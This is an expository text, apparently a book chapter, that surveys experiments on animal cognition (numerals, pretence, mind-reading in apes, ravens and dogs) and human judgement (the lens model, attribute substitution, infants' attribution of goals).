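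When we ask what listeners respond to, the dispute matters less than it may seem. A monkey can treat a call as evidence of a leopard even if the caller meant nothing by it, just as we can learn from smoke that there is a fire, although smoke doesn't refer to anything.

### Numerals in place of sweets

Apes can also learn to use signs that people invented. Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, gave two chimpanzees a task with two piles of one to six sweets each. The pile that one chimpanzee chose went to the other, and the chooser got the remaining pile. If the piles held two and five sweets, the chooser had to pick the two to get the five.

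Neither chimpanzee learned to select the smaller pile consistently. Both kept selecting the larger one and so kept getting the smaller reward. But when the experimenters replaced the sweets with Arabic numerals, the chooser immediately began to select the smaller numeral. *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Boysen, Berntson and colleagues, 1996) reports the same immediate change in every animal tested.

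Because the change was immediate, the chimpanzees had probably learned the rule while they were failing with the sweets. They seem to have known that choosing one pile would get them the other, and to have reached for the larger pile anyway. Hershberger's chicks may have been in a similar position when they ran toward a food cup, which made it move away.

Boysen and Berntson suggest that the sight of the sweets produces a strong tendency to reach for the larger amount, which interferes with what the animal has learned. A numeral gives the same information about quantity but is not food. In a later experiment, Berntson and his co-workers gave five experienced chimpanzees piles that mixed large and small sweets. The chimpanzees generally chose the pile with the greater total mass, and the size of the sweets affected their choices more than the number did. This fits the idea that the food itself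 attracted them, since a chimpanzee that only counted the sweets would have ignored their size.

Five sweets and the numeral 5 have the same relation to the reward, so a chimpanzee that responded only to quantity would have treated them alike. But the chimpanzees must have used some knowledge of quantity or order with the numerals, because the shape of a 2 doesn't show that it is less than a 5. Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson report that the animals that improved had previous training with numerical symbols.

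It is less clear that the numerals helped *because* they were symbols, since they also meant that the chimpanzees no longer had to choose by pointing at food. Piles of pebbles would be a useful comparison because they show a quantity without being food. If chimpanzees did just as well with pebbles, removing the sweets from view would be enough to help them. Numerals do this while keeping the one fact the chimpanzees need, the quantity each choice stands for.

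### Juice that isn't there

A chimpanzee that chooses a numeral soon receives real sweets, but in pretence the thing the sign stands for doesn't exist. Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, describes a family of views on which animals cannot significantly detach their thinking from what they currently perceive. If these views are right, an animal should be unable to keep track of a pretend object.

Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested whether a 43-year-old bonobo could represent pretend objects. Kanzi communicated with a board of symbols and could respond to spoken English. He first correctly pointed out real juice in all 18 trials. An experimenter then mimed pouring juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups, mimed emptying one cup back into the jug, and asked, "Where's the juice?" Kanzi got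 no reward or correction for his answers.

According to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026), Kanzi pointed to the cup that still held the pretend juice in 34 of 50 trials. In a similar experiment with a pretend grape and two jars, he chose correctly in 31 of 45 trials. In either experiment, guessing would produce a score at least this high less than 1% of the time.

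To check whether Kanzi thought the pretend juice was real, the experimenters put out a cup of real juice and an empty cup, and mimed pouring juice into the empty one. They also held the empty jug over the full cup without miming a pour, then asked Kanzi which cup he wanted. He chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials. In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, Krupenye explains that Kanzi would have chosen the cups equally often if he had thought both contained juice. The result is therefore evidence that he did not mistake the miming for real pouring.

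In Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, the biologist Daniel Povinelli suggests that Kanzi may simply have recognized which cup the researcher hadn't touched. Since she had mimed pouring into both cups, the objection is stronger as Smithsonian magazine's *Can Apes Play Pretend?* puts it, that Kanzi chose the cup she had handled less recently. This rule gives the right answer in every trial with pretend juice or a pretend grape. When one cup visibly contained juice, Kanzi didn't need a rule for choosing between empty cups, so his choice of the real juice is no evidence of whether he used one and doesn't exclude the objection.

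ScienceBlog's *The Bonobo Who Can Pretend* points out that an animal attracted to the cup the experimenter handled last would have chosen wrongly. However, an animal that avoided that cup would have chosen correctly.

The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez offers another explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026). Kanzi had learned to point to containers with something in them. When he had to choose between two cups that looked empty, he may have picked the one that nobody had turned over, in case it held something he couldn't see. The test with real juice doesn't rule this out, because he would prefer juice he could see to juice that might be there.

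A different sequence of actions would separate these explanations. The experimenter could mime filling both cups, mime emptying both, and then mime refilling one. If Kanzi was following the pretence, he should point to the refilled cup. If he was choosing the cup she had handled less recently, he should point to the other. If he was looking for a cup that nobody had turned over, he would have no basis for choosing. It would also help if someone who had not seen the miming asked where the juice was. In ScienceBlog's description, the experimenter who mimed the pouring also asked the question, so she knew the answer, as Clever Hans's questioners usually did.

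Kanzi's many errors also need explaining. If he followed the pretence on some of the pretend-juice trials and guessed on the rest, he followed it on only about 36% of them (0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68). He was not generally inattentive, since ScienceBlog reports that he chose correctly on about 99% of the rewarded trials with real juice or grapes that were mixed in. He may have been less careful when he had nothing to gain, or he may have found pretend objects hard to keep track of.

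Even if Kanzi did follow the pretence, he may not have been able to pretend himself. In The Independent's *Do apes have imagination?*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello distinguishes envisioning juice going into a cup from maintaining the pretence that it is real. To be convinced of the second, he would want to see Kanzi mime the pouring. Two-year-old children routinely do such things.

### From one animal to a species

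The experiments with monkeys, chimpanzees and Kanzi show that the physical features of the present stimulus don't always determine what an animal does. Diana monkeys responded differently to the same shrieks, and Kanzi chose between cups that looked the same. In each case the animal must have been influenced by what it had heard, seen or learned earlier. The experiments don't rule out learned associations between signs or, in Kanzi's case, a simple rule about which cup to avoid.

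A single ape such as Kanzi is enough to refute the claim that no ape can keep track of a pretend object, provided the simpler explanations fail, but not to show that apes usually do so. The primatologist Miquel Llorente, in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of reactions, compares Kanzi to a human genius, whose achievements show what a species is capable of but not what its average member does. Zuberbühler tested dozens of groups, so we can learn a good deal from his results about Diana monkeys in that forest. We should still be careful about extending them to other species, because the putty-nosed monkeys show that even a closely related species may use its calls differently.

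Kanzi's upbringing makes the problem worse, because he had spent his life among people and had used symbols since infancy. His training may have helped researchers detect an ability that all bonobos have, or it may have strengthened that ability, or created it. Bastos and Krupenye favour the first two possibilities and infer that the capacity probably dates back to the common ancestor of humans and bonobos, 6 to 9 million years ago. But if symbol training created Kanzi's ability, we could credit that ancestor only with the potential to acquire it. Testing apes with no such training could help to settle this. Researchers could have an actor mime pouring juice into one of two cups and then pretend to drink from the other, and check whether the apes seem surprised.

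## Do animals respond to minds or to behaviour?

A monkey that hears an eagle alarm may then see the eagle, but an animal can observe only signs that another animal sees something, such as where a rival's eyes point and whether anything blocks the rival's view. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others *mind-reading* or *theory of mind*, and since the 1970s they have disagreed about whether any animal besides humans has it. Much of the dispute concerns seeing, which seems easier to attribute than belief.

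### Competing for food

In 2000, Hare, Call and colleagues reported influential experiments in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (conspecifics are members of the same species). A subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one competed for two pieces of food. Dominants took nearly all the food they could see and reach. Subordinates often got food, however, when a barrier hid one piece from the dominant but not from them.

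A subordinate could do this by watching which way the dominant went and taking the other piece. To rule this out, in some experiments the researchers gave the subordinate a small head start, so that it had to choose before the dominant came in. Subordinates still preferred the hidden food. Hare and colleagues (2006) describe a follow-up in which subordinates were also more likely to approach food if the dominant had not seen anyone hide it.

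Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to repeat the main result in eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. Subordinates again ended up with more of the hidden food, but this could be just because the dominant took the visible piece and left. The more relevant measure is which piece the subordinate approaches first, and the chimpanzees showed no consistent preference for the hidden one. Those that tended to approach it first did so whether or not the barrier blocked the rival's view. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, says that the original team later had to work out how far apart to put the bananas to get a reliable effect. The effect therefore seems real but sensitive to the layout.

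### The logical problem

Even a perfectly reliable effect would have two possible explanations. A *mind-reading hypothesis* is that the subordinate takes the hidden banana because it thinks the dominant can't see it. A *behaviour-reading hypothesis* is that the subordinate has learned that dominants go for food in their *line of gaze* (food with an unobstructed straight line to their eyes), and never thinks about seeing.

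Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in 2003 and 2004 that experiments of this kind cannot favour the mind-reading hypothesis. A chimpanzee can work out what a rival sees only from observable evidence, such as the rival's line of gaze, so the mind-reading hypothesis already assumes that the chimpanzee notices the line of gaze. If the chimpanzee also knows how rivals treat food in their line of gaze, it can predict what the rival will do without attributing sight to it. Any evidence that the chimpanzee responds to what the rival sees is therefore also evidence that it responds to the rival's line of gaze. Philosophers call this the *logical problem*.

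Behaviour-reading in this sense can be sophisticated. Povinelli credits chimpanzees with abstract categories of posture, movement and barrier that they can apply to new cases, and he complains that critics mistake his view for behaviourism. He claims that these experiments provide no unique evidence that chimpanzees attribute seeing, but he doesn't claim to have shown that they don't.

In *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, Tomasello and Call (2006) object that the rules sceptics propose look ad hoc, and that there is rarely any evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn them. Povinelli answers that a chimpanzee has spent its lifetime watching others compete before it takes part in any experiment. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has a record of that lifetime.

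Errors may be more informative. In experiments by Povinelli and Timothy Eddy, young chimpanzees immediately begged from a person who faced them and not from one with her back turned. But they begged just as often from someone whose eyes were blindfolded as from someone with a blindfold over her mouth. They usually learned such distinctions within 4 to 20 trials. Povinelli thinks this fits an animal that relies on postures and faces. It could also fit an animal that knows others see but doesn't know that cloth over the eyes prevents it.

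The psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested looking for an *intervening variable*, an internal state that connects many cues to many responses. Suppose four cues (open eyes, a turned head, a clear path, good light) each affect three responses (hiding, waiting, fleeing). Separate rules would require 4 × 3 = 12 links, but a single intervening state would require only 4 + 3 = 7. This is a reason to believe that the state exists, but it does not establish what the state represents. It could represent "in the rival's line of gaze" just as well as "seen by the rival".

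### Lurz's coloured barriers

The philosopher Robert Lurz turned the sceptics' argument into a procedure, which Buckner (2014) describes in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*. It starts with the hypothesis that one animal expects another to do something because the other is in a certain mental state. It then replaces that mental state with the observable cues from which the first animal would have to infer it. For example, "the dominant will take the banana because it sees it" becomes "the dominant will take the banana because the banana is in its line of gaze". If both versions predict the same behaviour and the second is at least as plausible, the experiment has not solved the logical problem.

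Lurz showed that the recipe works against several experiments other sceptics had proposed. He then designed one he thought could withstand it. It tests whether a chimpanzee knows when something looks different to a rival from how it really is. A subordinate first learns that a dominant takes real, yellow bananas that it can see and reach but ignores fake, orange ones. Alone, the subordinate then learns from toys and other objects, but never from bananas, that clear barriers don't change how things look and that transparent red ones make yellow things look orange. In the final test, the dominant faces a yellow banana behind a red barrier and an orange banana behind a clear one. The subordinate can see the yellow banana directly and gets a head start.

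If the subordinate thinks about how things look to the dominant, it should expect the dominant to ignore the yellow banana, so it should take the banana itself. If it goes by the dominant's line of gaze, it should expect the dominant to want the banana, because the red barrier is transparent, so it should leave the banana alone.

Buckner replies that Lurz did not follow his own recipe. A mind-reader would need both the line of gaze and the barrier's colour to work out how the banana looks, so under the recipe a behaviour-reader gets both too. The behaviour-reader could then class "a yellow thing behind a red barrier" with "an orange thing in the open" as situations in which others behave alike. It has already seen the dominant ignore orange bananas in the open, so it would expect the dominant to ignore this one.

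| What the subordinate goes by | Expects the dominant to take the yellow banana? | Takes it itself? |
|---|---|---|
| How the banana looks to the dominant | No | Yes |
| Line of gaze only | Yes | No |
| Line of gaze and the barrier's colour | No | Yes |

Buckner illustrates such a class with a Japanese colleague who was learning to drive in Germany. In Japan, a flashing red light at night means stop and a flashing yellow one gives right of way. When the colleague saw a German driver slow at flashing yellow, he concluded that it meant what flashing red means in Japan. He could then predict what drivers would do at other German crossings without considering how anything looked to them.

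A subordinate could form its class by noticing that it first reacted to a yellow toy behind the red barrier as if the toy were orange. An experimenter could prevent this by never letting the subordinate handle objects behind the barriers. But the yellow toy would still seem to offer the same opportunities for action as an orange one, and Buckner argues that no control can separate how an object looks from what actions it seems to offer.

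A defender of Lurz might say that an animal able to group situations in this way is already reading minds, because it has linked scenes that differ in colour and layout by their effect on a viewer. Buckner considers this a reasonable answer. But if sophisticated use of cues counts as mind-reading, supporters of the earlier experiments can say that the animals in those experiments were reading minds too, and Lurz's design loses its special status.

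### The cow sceptic

Buckner thinks the recipe works so well because it has little to do with minds. We recognize cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure. If someone dressed a horse in a good cow costume, hid a loudspeaker nearby and spread some manure, we would all take it for a cow. Our "cow" state therefore fits this set of cues more closely than it fits cows. We can apply the recipe and replace "she thinks it is a cow" with "she detects cow-like looks, mooing and manure", and by the sceptic's reasoning it would follow that nobody has ever responded to a cow.

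Buckner concludes that the logical problem is a case of the distality problem. Anyone who believes that people represent cows must already have some account of how people represent cows and not just the cues that indicate them, and has to explain why the same account doesn't allow a chimpanzee to represent seeing and not just line of gaze.

The two cases aren't exactly alike. A line of gaze is a relation in the world between a rival's eyes and a banana, not a pattern on the chimpanzee's retina. Sceptics accept that chimpanzees can track this relation, so they need not doubt that people respond to cows. But they then need a reason to stop applying the recipe once they reach the line of gaze, rather than going on to replace the line of gaze with patterns of light.

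Perceptual constancy might give sceptics a reason to doubt that animals respond to minds, since it helps an animal keep track of sizes and positions but not of what goes on in another animal's mind. But people also represent hidden things, such as illnesses, that constancy alone does not reveal. A sceptic who argues this way must explain how people represent such things and show that chimpanzees can't represent seeing in the same way. Buckner is right that sceptics have not offered such a theory, though many of their opponents haven't either.

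### Learning new signs of seeing

Buckner's repair adapts Dretske's idea that a state can be about a snake if the animal keeps recruiting new cues for snakes. If an animal can learn new cues to what others see, combine them with old ones and drop those that mislead it, and if these changes help it track what others actually see more accurately, then its state is about seeing. Its tracking need not become perfect. Buckner points to a study in which students who were good at algebra still judged equations partly by the irrelevant spacing between symbols.

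Researchers could test whether a subordinate learns that a blind dominant's gaze is harmless. They could also let the subordinate see the barriers from one position and the food from another, so that it has to combine the two views to tell which food is safe.

The repair does make part of the question empirical. Suppose a subordinate sees a dominant bump into things and miss food in front of it. If the subordinate relies on line of gaze alone, it will have to learn separately that this dominant won't take visible food, threaten it or notice it with a female. If it attributes blindness to the dominant, it should change all these expectations together. However, a sceptic could still say that the subordinate relies on "line of gaze from working eyes".

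Buckner argues that the animal's needs determine whether its state is about seeing or about eye direction. A subordinate wants to avoid the beating it will get if the dominant sees it take the food, so eye direction matters to it only as evidence of seeing. But the subordinate needs to foresee the beating, so by the same reasoning its state could be about a coming attack, just as Millikan's theory made the kimu's state about the absence of snorf. Buckner's best reply would be that seeing also affects searching, threats and reactions to mating, so a single state that guides all the subordinate's expectations about these is more plausibly about seeing than about an attack. That reply depends on there being such a state, which the experiments with blind dominants could help to show.

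The appeal to an animal's needs doesn't always support the more generous attribution. Chimpanzees choose stones of suitable weight to crack nuts, but Povinelli suggests that they may represent only the effort of lifting the stones rather than their weight. Buckner accepts that his argument can't easily answer this, because effort itself matters to a chimpanzee.

### Ravens and a peephole

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test in which an animal tries on two pairs of goggles. They look the same except for their colour, but only one pair can be seen through. The animal then sees others wearing the goggles. Nothing in the wearers' behaviour reveals who can see, so the animal has to rely on its own experience of the goggles.

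Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, adapted this for ravens, which store food and steal from each other's stores. They first gave ten hand-raised ravens food in a room next to one that held another raven. The birds finished hiding their food sooner, and went back less often to improve the hiding places, when a window between the rooms was open than when it was closed. All but one of the birds then learned to look through a peephole to see where a person was hiding cheese in the next room. The other was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out.

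In the test, the window was closed, a peephole was open and the next room was empty, but a hidden loudspeaker played the sounds of a raven. The birds finished hiding food sooner than when the window and peepholes were closed, and went back less often to improve their hiding places. The reported statistics imply that all nine birds were faster. Their behaviour didn't differ significantly from when the window was open, although the difference in speed was significant before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

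The ravens could not have been following another bird's gaze, since no bird was there. They also could not have been remembering how other ravens behaved at peepholes, because they had never seen one use a peephole. The experiment therefore rules out behaviour-reading explanations that rely on visible or remembered gaze.

Other explanations are still possible. Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, praise the study but suggest that the birds may have been reacting protectively to a strange situation. Bugnyar and colleagues point out that the ravens still went back to look at their stores about as often as before, so they were not cautious about everything. But the closed-peephole trials used the sounds of live birds, while the open-peephole trials used recordings. Playing the recordings with the peepholes closed would show whether the open peephole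 changed the ravens' behaviour.

The ravens also didn't reliably hide food where nobody could see it through the peephole. On average they made 2.78 stores out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be chance. This counts equally against the idea that they worked out what another bird would see and the idea that they worked out lines of gaze through the hole. A simpler rule, "if you hear a raven and the hole is open, act as you do when watched", fits the results better than either. The birds would still have had to form that rule from their own use of the hole.

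### Apes and a curtain

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape became familiar with one of two cloth barriers that looked the same from a distance. One was opaque, and the other was see-through from close up. The apes later watched a video in which a man saw an ape-like character hide an object in one of two boxes. After the man went behind a barrier that looked like the one they knew, the character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back and reached between the boxes, an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked.

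If an ape thought the man couldn't see through the barrier, it should have expected him to search the first box. The researchers took the time each ape spent looking at that box, subtracted the time it spent looking at the other, and divided by the total. An ape that looked at the first box for two seconds and the other for one would score (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque scored higher (p = 0.033), and only they looked at the first box more than expected by chance.

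The evidence is fairly weak. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the reach, 13 in the opaque group and 17 in the other. The two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. Attempts to repeat this version of the looking test with human infants and adults have mostly failed, though Kano and colleagues reproduced their own earlier result with apes.

Both groups watched the same video, so the finding, if it holds, rules out an explanation based on the simple rule that "people search where they last saw a thing", with seeing judged from visible behaviour. Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, argue that a rule about geometry could still explain the result. An ape may have learned that this curtain does not block the line between a viewer and an object, and then applied that to the man. They compare the curtain to an empty frame turned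 edge-on. An ape could remember that nothing in the frame blocks the line between a man and a banana without having any concept of seeing.

But an empty frame blocks nobody's view, whereas the curtain looked opaque from where the ape sat and was see-through only from nearby. A rule that the curtain "doesn't block the line" is therefore false for the ape and true for the man. To give the right answer, the rule has to include who is looking and from how far away, which makes it much more like a rule about seeing. Kano and colleagues accept that a line-of-sight account is still possible. They also cite a 2018 study in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors, as evidence that chimpanzees can distinguish seeing from a direct line of gaze.

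Even if the apes did attribute something to the man, it need not have been a belief. *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading* (Michael and Christensen, 2016) describes an intermediate theory by Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill. On this theory, an observer can track where an agent last *encountered* an object, meaning where it was last in the agent's view. This record, called a *registration*, becomes false if someone moves the object while the agent isn't looking. An ape could use it to predict a search in the wrong box without understanding that people represent things in different ways. Lurz's experiment would still be useful, because a record of locations doesn't include how a yellow banana looks to someone behind a red barrier.

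### Dogs and two tunnels

Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, gave dogs a similar test with two tunnels, one containing a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. From where the dogs started, they could see the tunnels but not the screens. Of 32 dogs in the first experiment, 23 went first to the transparent screen when they wanted to watch a person on the other side. But when she looked through a tunnel towards a bucket, they followed her gaze just as readily whether the screen was opaque or transparent. In a second experiment, 60 other dogs could steal forbidden food while she hid behind a curtain between the tunnels. They did not prefer the food that the opaque screen hid from her.

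These results don't contradict the ape study, since a different species did a different task. Karg and colleagues (2015) found that chimpanzees also failed a gaze-following version, with masks, but passed a version in which they could steal food. The dogs failed both versions, even though dogs often respond to where people look and these dogs had learned what the screens did to their own view. Predicting another's behaviour seems to take more than this knowledge. But the stealing test may have given the dogs little reason to use what they had learned, because a dog that took the visible treat first could usually eat the hidden one too.

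## Human judgement: the cue and the thing judged

People also have to use cues to judge many things they cannot observe, such as how long a patient will live or how well a job applicant will work. Research on people has a great advantage over research on apes or dogs, because researchers can ask a person for dozens of numerical judgements of the same kind, look up the right answers, and measure how closely the judgements follow the cues and how closely they follow the thing judged.

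### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the *lens model* for this purpose, from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) describe its parts in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. The distal thing that the person has to judge, the *criterion*, is on one side, and the judgement is on the other. The cues lie between them and act as the lens through which the person views the criterion. Each cue is related to the criterion with a certain strength, and the person may rely on it too much or too little.

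Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgement in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship.

A psychologist could end up with a correlation of 0.47 because inkblots reveal little about IQ, because she gives the four scores the wrong weights, or because she weights them differently from one patient to the next. The *lens model equation* separates these possibilities:

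r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

To use it, a researcher fits two formulas, each of which is a weighted sum of the cues. One predicts the criterion as well as possible, and the other predicts the judge's estimates as well as possible. The terms are as follows:

- r_a, *achievement*, is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the criterion.
- R_e, *predictability*, is the correlation between the criterion and the formula that predicts it. It is low if the cues say little about the criterion.
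- R_s, *consistency*, is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the formula that predicts them. It is low if she uses the cues differently on different occasions.
- G, *knowledge*, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if she weights the cues much as she should.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained.

Suppose that knowledge, consistency and predictability are all 0.8 and C is zero. Achievement is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so three fairly good scores produce a mediocre result. Now suppose that the psychologist notices something useful that the formulas omit, such as the patient's vocabulary, raising C to 0.3. The second part of the equation then adds 0.3 × √(0.36 × 0.36) = 0.108, and achievement rises to 0.62.

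The worked example is close to the average. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The means were 0.81 for knowledge, 0.79 for predictability, 0.80 for consistency, 0.05 for C and 0.55 for achievement. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

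Judges' weights were closer to the ideal in tasks with two or three cues, where knowledge averaged 0.88, than in tasks with more cues, where it averaged 0.71. C was higher when judges had to find the cues themselves (0.13) than when researchers supplied them (0.03). This suggests that the judges were using information the researchers had left out of their formulas.

A formula that copies a judge's own weights can be more accurate than the judge, because it applies the weights the same way every time. In the worked example, this would raise consistency to 1 and achievement to 0.64. Across Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks, such formulas also averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people they copied.

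Later estimates vary with the kind of study. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) excluded studies in which people received feedback or could learn during the task. Mean achievement across the remaining 31 studies was 0.39, or 0.45 after correction for measurement error and similar problems. Experts did about as well as students. Teachers seem to judge their own pupils' academic achievement more accurately. *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (Kaufmann, 2024), a review of 122 studies, found a mean correlation of 0.58 between their judgements and measures such as test scores, or 0.65 after correction. One likely reason is that teachers see their pupils every day and so have far more information than four scores.

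The equation fits a single set of weights to everything a person does in a task. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, object that this hides how people adjust as they learn. Someone who relies on the wrong cue for the first half of a task and the right one for the second half looks merely inconsistent. In their model, a person can become more sensitive to the cues' real validity with experience, and the model fits both people's choices and how long they take to choose.

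The lens model also bears on the distality problem. When C is zero, achievement cannot exceed consistency, because the equation multiplies consistency by two numbers that are at most 1. The judgement therefore fits some weighted sum of the cues at least as well as it fits the thing judged. But Hammond's psychologists were trying to estimate IQ, not a weighted sum of inkblot scores, and they would presumably have accepted that a patient's IQ score could prove them wrong. So what a judgement is about depends partly on what the judge would count as a mistake.

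### Answering an easier question

A person who sets out to judge one attribute, the target, may judge an easier one instead and give the result as her answer about the target. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this *attribute substitution* in 2002. They expect it to happen when the target is hard to assess, a related attribute comes readily to mind, and the person doesn't notice and correct the switch.

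In a well-known example reported in 1988, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. According to a passage by Kahneman and colleagues on Econlib, the correlation between the answers was −0.012 for students who answered the happiness question first and 0.66 for those who answered the dating question first. Thinking about their dates seems to have led the second group to judge their happiness partly by their love lives. But a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation in happiness unexplained (1 − 0.66² = 0.56), so these students were not all simply reporting on their love lives.

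Other evidence suggests that the order of questions usually matters much less. On Replication Index, Ulrich Schimmack cites his 2005 meta-analysis with Shigehiro Oishi, which found that earlier questions had only small and inconsistent effects on ratings of well-being. A related study from 1983 found that people rate their whole lives as better when the weather is good, but Data Colada reports that the effect was basically zero in Australian data with 90,000 observations. The comparison is imperfect because the original study focused on days when the weather should have had a large effect on mood, while the Australian survey covered the whole year. Still, the experiment with dates illustrates substitution better than it shows how common substitution is.

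We can't tell from a judge's accuracy in ordinary cases whether she is using a substitute. If the substitute has a correlation of 0.51 with the target, someone who reports only the substitute, without error, will be as accurate as the judge who scored 0.8 on each of knowledge, consistency and predictability. To tell the two judges apart, we need cases where the substitute and the target differ.

In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman reported a study of patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, and rated the whole experience afterwards. The procedures lasted between 4 and 66 minutes, but the overall ratings were almost unrelated to their length (a correlation of 0.03). The ratings correlated much more strongly (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain at the end. In a later experiment, doctors left the instrument in place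 without moving it for about an extra minute in half the patients, chosen at random. The extra minute was uncomfortable, so it added to the total pain, but it meant that the procedure never ended in severe pain. These patients rated the experience better than the others did.

However, the patients may not have thought they were supposed to rate the total. This doubt applies less to prices. A set of ten good sports cards plus three poor ones is worth at least as much as the ten good cards alone, since the buyer can throw the poor ones away. Jonathan Alevy and colleagues had people bid on sets like these. Among inexperienced buyers who saw only one of the sets, the average bid was $4.05 for the smaller set and $1.82 for the larger. When buyers saw both sets together, the average bid was $2.89 for the smaller set and $3.32 for the larger. Buyers who saw a single set seem to have judged it by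 its typical card.

The comparison also suggests that the buyers knew what they were supposed to judge, because they corrected themselves once they could see that one set contained the other. Substituting an attribute for the thing judged is different from using it as a cue to that thing. A doctor who uses fever as a cue to infection will not be reassured by a normal temperature if she learns that the patient has just taken aspirin, but a doctor who has unknowingly asked whether the patient is hot instead of whether he is ill will still be reassured.

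### Goals in a film of moving shapes

People also judge goals from cues. The criterion is the goal, if there is one. The cues include where the animal, person or learned system heads, what it avoids and what it does when something gets in its way.

Heider, who had the original idea of the lens, made a film with Marianne Simmel to study such judgements. In the film, which they described in 1944, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 students to watch it and write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in terms of geometry. The others described the actions of living things, usually people. In a typical account, the large triangle is a bully who fights the small one and then chases the disc around the room.

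The students may have described the triangles as wanting things without believing that they did, just as we can say that a character in a novel wants revenge without thinking that she exists. But nobody had told them to describe the shapes as people, so the movements must have strongly suggested goals.

Attributing goals to the shapes also makes the film much easier to describe. "The triangle chases the disc" covers movements to the left, to the right and through the door, which otherwise have little in common. Bennett's unity condition requires this kind of simplification, but it concerns what something does across a range of situations, and the film shows only one short sequence.

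### What infants expect

Infants can't report what they see, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a *habituation* experiment, an infant sees the same event repeatedly until she looks at it much less. The experimenter then changes the event. If she looks longer, she has presumably noticed something new or unexpected.

György Gergely and colleagues used this method with 12-month-olds in 1995. One group repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. A control group saw the same jump, but the barrier was not in the circle's path. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed both groups two new events. In one, the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

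Infants who had seen the small circle jump over the barrier looked longer at the jump than at the straight path, but the control group did not. If the first group had noticed only the movement, the straight path should have surprised them more, because the jump was familiar. Gergely and colleagues concluded that these infants saw the jump as a means of reaching the large circle, and expected the small circle to take the most efficient route the situation allowed. The control group had seen only pointless jumps, so they had no reason to expect efficiency. In a later study, Gergely Csibra and colleagues found the same effect at 9 months but not at 6 months.

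In 1998, Amanda Woodward reported experiments on which object infants take to be the goal of a person's reach. Infants repeatedly saw a person reach for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, and the person reached either along a new path for the same toy or along the old path for the other toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached for the other toy, so the change of toy mattered more to them than the change of path. They did not show this pattern when a rod about the size of an arm touched the toys. Woodward found the effect again at 6 months, and a weaker version at 5 months.

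In both experiments, infants treated two different movements as alike because they led to the same result. A description of the movements alone would not predict this. But the infants could have learned something simpler than a goal, such as an association between this hand and this toy. The comparison with the rod makes it less likely that infants link any moving thing with what it touches, but they have much more experience of hands than of rods.

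The psychologist David Premack objected that infants need not assume that agents are rational. Woodward's results partly support him, because infants seem to learn which toy the person is after even though neither is the more efficient choice. Gergely's results are harder to explain without some expectation of efficiency, but that expectation could be a fairly modest rule. By their first birthday, infants have often seen people and animals go straight towards things and go around whatever is in the way. They could expect the circle to do the same without any idea of what would be sensible.

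Csibra, Gergely and colleagues later tested how flexibly infants use this expectation. They showed 12-month-olds a similar jump, with a screen hiding the place where a barrier might be. When they removed the screen, the infants looked longer if there was no barrier, so they seem to have inferred from the jump that something must be there. This goes beyond expecting a straight path when the way is clear, but an infant who had learned that things usually jump over something could make the same inference. To test Premack's objection properly, experimenters would need obstacles and movements so unfamiliar that infants could not have learned how they go together.

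### Inferring a goal from a path

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned the assumption of efficiency into a mathematical model in 2009. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it efficiently. In *inverse planning*, an observer sees the actions and works out which goal would make them efficient. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | path, setting) is proportional to P(path | goal, setting) × P(goal)

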